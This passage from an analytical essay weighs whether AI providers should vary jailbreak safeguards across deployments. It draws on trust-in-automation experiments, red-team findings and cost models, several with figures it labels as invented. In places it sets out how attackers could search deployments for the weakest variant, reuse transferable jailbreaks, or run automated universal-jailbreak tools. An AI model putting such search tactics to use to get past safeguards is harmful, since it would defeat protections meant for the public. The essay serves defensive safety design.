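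If safeguards had varied by deployment and the technique had worked on only a few variants, Anthropic could have argued that most customers were never exposed and offered to suspend only the vulnerable deployments. But it would first have had to test the others while the government waited for the results. A narrower suspension also might not have complied with the controls, which restricted access by nationality.

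### Experiments on errors and explanations

The public reaction to Fable 5 came from people angry enough to write about it, so it is a poor measure of how most customers felt. Researchers who study trust in automation have run controlled experiments on a related question, which is how people treat an automated aid after it makes mistakes.

In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) showed students pictures of terrain and asked whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also gave its judgment. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even a reliable one. When the researchers explained why the aid might make mistakes, trust and reliance recovered, even when they were unwarranted.

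Too much explanation can also reduce trust. In *How Much Information?* (2016), Kizilcec studied students in an online course that used an algorithm to process their grades. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they received some explanation of how it worked. More detail than that eroded their trust again. A refusal resembles a disappointing grade, so a short reason may preserve more trust than a full account of the classifier.

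The pattern of errors also matters. In *Beyond Accuracy*, by Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), people decided whether to accept an aid's recommendations about items on a simulated production line. They did better when the aid's mistakes followed a simple, consistent rule than when the mistakes were partly random, because they could learn when to overrule it. In related work on updates, Bansal and colleagues found that a more accurate version of an aid could make the human and the aid perform worse together if it failed on cases the old version had handled correctly. Rotating safeguards could cause the same difficulty, since what a developer had learned about one variant might be useless for the next.

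But inconsistency can also have a benefit. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) asked people in a flight simulation to watch an automatic monitoring system while doing other tasks. They became complacent when the system's reliability stayed constant, and missed more of its failures than when it alternated between high and low reliability. An operator who knows that a safeguard varies might check its results more carefully and build in an alternative.

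None of these experiments involved a language model refusing a request. Their participants could usually do the task themselves, whereas a customer whose request is blocked may have no other way to get an answer. The results support explaining errors and keeping them consistent, but they can't show how many customers would leave a provider that randomized its safeguards.

### Notices, fallback models and verified access

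The easiest remedy is to notify users when a safeguard acts. This would have met the main objection to the hidden safeguard, because users would have known when an answer came from a weaker model. A notice also lets software count how often a safeguard acts, which an operator needs in order to notice a change. However, attackers can use the notice too, which is the reason Anthropic gave for hiding the safeguard.

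Adding a reason helps a legitimate user more than it helps an attacker, as long as the reason is general. If the security team is told that its triage question triggered a cybersecurity filter, it can act on that, perhaps by applying for more access. An attacker who asked for an exploit would learn nothing new from the same message, but would gain far more from seeing the exact phrase that triggered the filter. If safeguards vary by deployment, naming only the category would be misleading, because it would not explain why another product answered. To be honest with users, the provider would also have to tell them that decisions can differ between deployments. Given the experiment with the camouflaged soldier, the provider should also take care that a good explanation doesn't make users trust a poor filter.

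Fallback models lower the stakes of each decision. If the vendor's variant flags the triage question and the in-house assistant's does not, the vendor's customer still gets an answer from Opus 4.8, though the two products still differ in quality. According to the revised system card, Anthropic's own apps switch automatically and name the model that answered. The API lets the developer choose whether to switch, while some other Claude interfaces always switch and record that they did so. A developer who ignores that record would give customers answers that varied in quality without notice, much as the original safeguard did.

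A fallback also works only if the weaker model's answer is safe enough. That was plausible for much of Fable 5's safety margin, since Anthropic had found that older models could already do the work described in the Amazon report. The weaker model also has to refuse any request that no model should answer.

Verified access goes further by removing the safeguard for people with a good reason to use the blocked capability. Alongside the cybersecurity program described earlier, Anthropic planned one that would give selected biology researchers Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cybersecurity safeguards. Limiting the exemption to one field also limits what an attacker gains by stealing an approved account. But the program would begin with a small number of researchers, so the filter would still apply to most users who asked about proteins. In September 2026, Anthropic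 kept the division between a public model with extra safeguards and a restricted one with fewer, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

A provider that varied its safeguards could combine these remedies. It could give verified customers a fixed variant, notify them before changing it, and let them test their own requests on the replacement. Everyone else would get a notice, a general reason, and a fallback where one was safe. The provider would have to monitor the fixed variants, because a jailbreak that worked on one would keep working until the next change.

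## When variation is worth its cost: a worked comparison

Notices, fallback models and extra testing all cost money, so a provider considering variation needs a rough idea of what it would save. That depends mostly on whether the harm grows with each deployment an attack reaches or a single success is enough to cause it.

Suppose a provider with 1,000 deployments can either use the same safeguard for all of them or give each one its own variant. No provider appears to have published figures for this choice, so most of the inputs below are invented.

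| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 1,000 | Invented |
| Transfer rate between variants | 2.75% | Borrowed from Vörös |
| Jailbreaks that attackers find per year | 4 | Invented |
| Loss per compromised deployment | $5,000 | Invented |
| Chance that a given variant is seriously weak | 0.5% | Invented |

### Case A: every deployment adds to the damage

An operator's assistant may be able to read customer records or issue refunds. A jailbreak that can make such assistants act against their operators does more damage with every product it works on. Under the shared safeguard, a jailbreak that works on one deployment works on all 1,000, and the loss is $5 million. With 1,000 variants, it works on the deployment where the attacker developed it and on 2.75% of the other 999, or about 28 deployments in total, and the loss is about $140,000.

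The borrowed rate is optimistic because it measures transfer from an ordinary model to a salted copy, not between two salted copies. Vörös also tested only models with 7 billion parameters.

Transfer between copies can be much higher. It ranged from 0.1% to 47.7% across all the methods and attacks that Zhang and colleagues tested on image classifiers. The highest figure came from a weaker decoy design that left some pictures without a nearby decoy. At 0.1%, a jailbreak would work on about two of the 1,000 deployments, and at 47.7%, on about 478. Zhang and colleagues also note that attacks transfer more easily between copies with the same architecture and training data than between unrelated models. A provider's variants would probably share both.

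An average transfer rate also doesn't show how the damage is distributed. Each jailbreak might work on a different set of 28 deployments, or one jailbreak in 36 might work on all 1,000 while the rest work only on the deployment where the attacker found them. The average loss is about the same, but in the second case a provider that faces four jailbreaks a year would see almost no spread in most years and lose $5 million to a single jailbreak about once every nine years.

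### Case B: one success is enough

Some answers are equally dangerous whichever product gives them. An attacker who gets a working recipe for a nerve agent from one product gains nothing by getting it again from another, and can choose any product that is open to the public. Anthropic's draft severity scale allows for this kind of harm by letting a reviewer raise a jailbreak's rating because of a single output, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.

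If each variant independently has a 0.5% chance of being seriously weak, the chance that at least one of *n* variants is weak is

1 − 0.995^*n*.

| Variants | Chance that at least one is seriously weak |
|---|---|
| 1 (a shared safeguard) | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% |

The expected number of weak deployments is five under either approach. A shared safeguard has a 0.5% chance of being weak in all 1,000 deployments, while variants will almost certainly include a few weak ones, and in Case B a few are enough. To bring the risk back down to 0.5%, each of the 1,000 variants could have only about a 5-in-a-million chance of being weak, which no realistic amount of expert testing could show.

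The calculation also favors variation by assuming that a shared safeguard is as likely to be weak as any one variant (0.5%). A provider with only one safeguard can concentrate its testing on it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 GPU for an automated search for universal jailbreaks in its GPT-5.6 models. Divided among 1,000 variants, that would be about 700 hours each.

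On the other hand, variants from the same generator would not be fully independent. If they all had the same weaknesses, either every variant would be weak or none would, and the risk would stay at 0.5%. But a jailbreak would then transfer easily from one variant to another, so the provider would lose most of the benefit in Case A. The differences that keep a jailbreak from spreading in Case A can also leave one variant much weaker than the others in Case B.

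Safeguards can differ widely in strength. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who leads the red team at the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that the team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on biological misuse but about ten minutes on other harmful requests. Across recent models from different providers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies attributes these gaps mainly to how much work the companies put into each safeguard. One provider's variants would all get similar attention, so they should differ less in strength.

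### Searching for the weak variant

A weak variant is useful only to attackers who can find it. If they try deployments in random order, they need to try 139 for an even chance of reaching a weak one.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives some idea of how long it might take to break a system's safeguards. The institute tested the safeguards against biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. An expert broke the earlier system's safeguards in ten minutes with a publicly known technique. Breaking the later system's took more than seven hours and a new universal jailbreak.

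Suppose a weak variant takes ten minutes to break, as the earlier system did, and an attacker gives up on each deployment after ten minutes. Trying 139 deployments would take about 23 hours. If an ordinary variant takes seven hours to break, the attacker would do better to keep working on one deployment. Weak variants therefore offer a shortcut only when ordinary ones can withstand more than about 23 hours of expert effort. Providers with very strong safeguards, such as the Anthropic classifiers that withstood more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, have the most to lose from variation in Case B, because the weakest variant matters most for them.

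Automation would reduce the effort the search takes. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how Davies's team used a custom algorithm to send a model thousands of prompts until it gave instructions for making a lethal mixture. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker with such a tool could run it against one variant after another.

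But searching also exposes the attacker. Suppose the provider has a 2% chance (another invented figure) of catching the attacker at each deployment and can then shut them out everywhere. If *q* is the chance that a deployment is weak and *d* is the chance of detection there, the attacker finds a weak deployment before losing access with probability

*q* / (*q* + *d* − *qd*).

With *q* at 0.5% and *d* at 2%, that is about 20%, far below 99.3% but still 40 times the 0.5% risk with a shared safeguard. If the provider caught the attacker half the time at each deployment, the risk would still be about 1%. In Case B, variation would be no riskier than a shared safeguard only if the provider stopped nearly every attacker after the first deployment.

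The institute's figures probably understate the effort a real attacker would need. When the institute tested OpenAI's biosecurity safeguards, OpenAI gave it internal policy guidance and access to the reasoning of its safety monitors, and switched off some mitigations and enforcement. A real attacker would have none of that information and could lose accounts.

### Variation that only makes a safeguard stricter

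A provider can avoid most of the weakest-variant problem by making every variant at least as strict as a well-tested baseline. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post published shortly before the release of GPT-6 Astra, describes one such safeguard, in which the model refuses a broader range of potentially risky cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained the model to have an adjustable refusal boundary.

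An attacker who opens new accounts in search of a weaker variant would presumably get, at best, the default safeguard that most customers have. The variation also depends on something OpenAI has noticed about the account, rather than on chance. A security researcher whose account OpenAI has flagged by mistake would still get more refusals than a colleague, but someone could at least review the decision to flag it.

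The same approach could work with random variation. If the provider kept its tested classifier everywhere and added a different extra classifier to each deployment, a request would have to pass both. The chance that an attacker finds a seriously weak deployment could then be no higher than the chance that the shared classifier is weak. But every extra classifier would add false refusals. The approach also wouldn't cover variants that alter the prompt or the model itself, because those changes can weaken a safeguard, as typos seem to have done for Phi-4.

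### A break-even rule for Case A

In Case A, variation has a clearer benefit, which the provider can compare with its cost. Let *j* be the number of jailbreaks per year, *n* the number of deployments, *t* the transfer rate and *L* the loss per compromised deployment. The expected yearly losses are

shared safeguard: *j* × *n* × *L*

variants: *j* × (1 + (*n* − 1)*t*) × *L*.

Subtracting the second from the first gives a saving of *j* × (*n* − 1)(1 − *t*) × *L*. When there are many deployments, the saving per deployment is very close to *j*(1 − *t*)*L*. Variation is therefore worthwhile if

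*j* × (1 − *t*) × *L* > *c*,

where *c* is the extra yearly cost per deployment of testing, false refusals and support. With the inputs above and the transfer rate rounded to 3%, the left side is 4 × 0.97 × $5,000 = $19,400. If variation costs less than that per deployment, it pays for itself.

The next table changes one input at a time. The transfer rates are borrowed, and the other values are invented.

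| Change | Most that variation could cost per deployment each year |
|---|---|
| None | $19,400 |
| Transfer rate of 0.1% (lowest in Zhang and colleagues) | $19,980 |
| Transfer rate of 47.7% (highest in Zhang and colleagues) | $10,460 |
| Transfer rate of 89% (highest in Tan and colleagues) | $2,200 |
| One jailbreak per year | $4,850 |
| Twelve jailbreaks per year | $58,200 |
| Loss of $500 per compromised deployment | $1,940 |
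| Loss of $50,000 per compromised deployment | $194,000 |

The loss per compromised deployment matters most, because an estimate of it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. An agent with access to payroll can do far more harm than a bot that answers questions about opening hours. The transfer rate matters much less once it is low. Reducing it from 3% to zero would raise the limit by only about 3%, so a provider with a rate that low would learn more by studying its operators' losses than by trying to make its variants even more different.

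The costs are harder to estimate. Suppose a deployment handles a million legitimate requests a year and variation causes false refusals of another 0.05% of them. The 0.05% comes from the share of real traffic that Anthropic's production classifiers flagged, and the other figures are invented. If each of the 500 extra refusals wastes $10 of someone's time, and testing and support add $4,000, variation costs $9,000 a year per deployment, well under $19,400. But the cost of false refusals grows with traffic, while the loss from a jailbreak may not. If it doesn't, the shared safeguard would be the better choice for this deployment above about 3.1 million requests a year.

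A provider could also apply the rule to each deployment separately, using variants for agents that can move money or read private records and keeping the shared safeguard on products with heavy traffic and little to steal.

### One shared safeguard with fast patches

The rule assumes that attackers use each jailbreak on every deployment before anyone stops them. If the provider fixes a shared safeguard quickly, they will reach only some. With *f* as the share of deployments they reach before the fix, the saving from variation falls to

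*j* × (1 − *t*) × *L* × *f*.

Suppose attackers try a jailbreak on ten new deployments a day, an invented rate. If a fix takes one day, they reach 1% of the deployments, and variation saves $194 per deployment. If it takes 18 days, they reach 18%, and variation saves about $3,500, still less than the $9,000 cost in the example. Variation would pay for itself only if a fix took more than 46 days.

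The 18-day figure comes from the case of Claude Fable 5. It is the time between the start of the export controls and their removal, by which point Anthropic had trained its new classifier. It is only a rough guide to how long a patch takes, because some of that time went to reviewing the Amazon report. The model came back on Anthropic's own services first, with AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry to follow, so even a shared safeguard can reach customers at different times.

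Releasing an update quickly does not prove that it works. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, UK testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had flagged for the test, including multi-step ones. OpenAI made several updates, but the testers could not verify the final version. Varying the safeguard would have given them more versions to check.

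Some jailbreaks are also hard to fix quickly. Anthropic's draft scale lets reviewers raise a rating when a jailbreak exploits a basic ability of the model and will take a long time to patch. For example, if a jailbreak exploits the model's ability to follow a role-play scenario, the provider can't simply remove that ability. Variation would be more valuable against such a jailbreak, provided the variants didn't all share the weakness.

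Fixing a shared classifier can also reduce false refusals. Fable 5 launched with a very broad biology classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that the company rewrote the rules behind it over several weeks to allow more harmless uses. With a shared classifier, a biologist whose request was wrongly blocked could benefit from such a correction without knowing which variant had blocked it.

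A stronger shared safeguard also reduces the number of successful jailbreaks, leaving fewer losses for variation to prevent. OpenAI reports that Astra itself refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share not refused fell from 41% to 8.5%. If successful jailbreaks per year fell in the same proportion, the maximum value of variation would drop from $19,400 to about $4,000 per deployment, even with no patches. These are OpenAI's own figures for one layer of its safeguards, so the real effect could be larger or smaller.

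However, central defenses have not stopped determined experts. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by the time of its trends report. Davies expects attacks to become more complex as defenses improve. A provider with a shared safeguard should expect people to break it occasionally and has to limit the damage when they do.

Account bans work better in a provider's own app, where the provider can ban users directly, than in an operator's product. There, the provider may see only the operator's account, and banning that would cut off all the legitimate users too. Unless operators tell the provider which user sent each request, a user banned by one operator can move to another. Bans are therefore probably least effective against the attacks in Case A.

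### Do variants slow a patch down?

How much work it takes to fix a reported jailbreak depends on what varies between deployments. If the provider adds a small random component to one shared classifier, it can correct the shared part once and send the update to everyone. It could also put a new filter for the jailbreak in front of all 1,000 variants. But if each deployment has a separately trained classifier, the engineers may have to retrain many of them and then check each one for new false refusals.

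Computing time is unlikely to be the main obstacle. OpenAI retests Astra against the jailbreaks it found in earlier rounds of testing. Suppose a provider has 500 old jailbreaks and tries each one 20 times after every patch. That is 10,000 runs for a shared safeguard and 10 million for 1,000 variants. At one cent per run, the bill rises from $100 to $100,000, or $100 per deployment. Reviewing the results would be a bigger problem. If one run in 1,000 needed a person to look at it, the staff would have 10,000 responses to read instead of 10. (All of these figures are invented.)

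Variants also allow a quick remedy that a shared safeguard does not. Once engineers know which deployments are vulnerable, they can move them to a different variant while they work on a permanent fix. At a transfer rate of 2.75%, only about 28 deployments would need to move. Their users might get different answers to some legitimate requests the next day, which is a smaller problem than losing the model altogether.

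A slower patch does little harm if few jailbreaks transfer. Suppose a fix takes 18 days with a shared safeguard and 60 days with variants. Attackers who try ten deployments a day would compromise all 180 they try under the shared safeguard. With variants, they would try 600 but compromise only about 17 at a transfer rate of 2.75%. At a rate of 47.7%, they would compromise about 286, more than under the shared safeguard. The two approaches lead to equal losses at a transfer rate of 30%, which is 18 divided by 60. A provider can use the same ratio to decide how much delay it can accept.

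### Choosing a design

A provider that faces both kinds of harm could vary some safeguards and keep others the same across deployments. UK AISI notes that some safeguards, such as extra monitoring models, cover only one category of misuse. The provider could therefore keep one heavily tested classifier for chemical and biological weapons, where a single answer may be enough to cause harm, and vary the safeguards against misuse of operators' agents. It is harder to decide whether to vary cybersecurity safeguards, because a single answer that reveals an unknown flaw in common software can lead to attacks on thousands of organizations.

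It could also vary the form of its prompts, such as by using the random tags AWS recommends, without intending to change which requests the model refuses. In Case A, this can stop some prompt injections, but it does little against a role-play jailbreak, which doesn't depend on the format.

The table compares this design with three others. "Account" means an end user's account. The entries assume that the variants can be weaker than a shared baseline.

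| | Random on each request | Fixed per account | Fixed per deployment | Varied form, constant policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable refusals | The same user can get different answers | Stable for one user, but colleagues may differ | Stable within a product, but products may differ | Refusals should rarely change |
| Testing | Many repeated runs to estimate average rates | Tests on every variant, with expert attacks on a sample | Tests on every variant, with expert attacks on a sample | One main set of tests, plus a check that the form does not affect decisions |
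| Reproducing reports | Needs the random choice for that request | Needs the account's variant | Needs the deployment's variant | Usually possible with any form |
| Trust | Users can retry, but the provider cannot give a good reason for a refusal | Two users of one product may compare answers | Operators cannot explain why another product answers | Little to explain |
| Case A: damage grows with each deployment | Little protection if attackers can retry | Some protection if accounts are hard to open | Strong protection if the transfer rate is low | Protects against attacks that depend on the format |
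| Case B: one success is enough | Little protection, because attackers need only one lucky try | Can raise the risk, because each new account may have a weaker variant | Can raise the risk, because attackers can look for the weakest deployment | Little effect on most jailbreaks |
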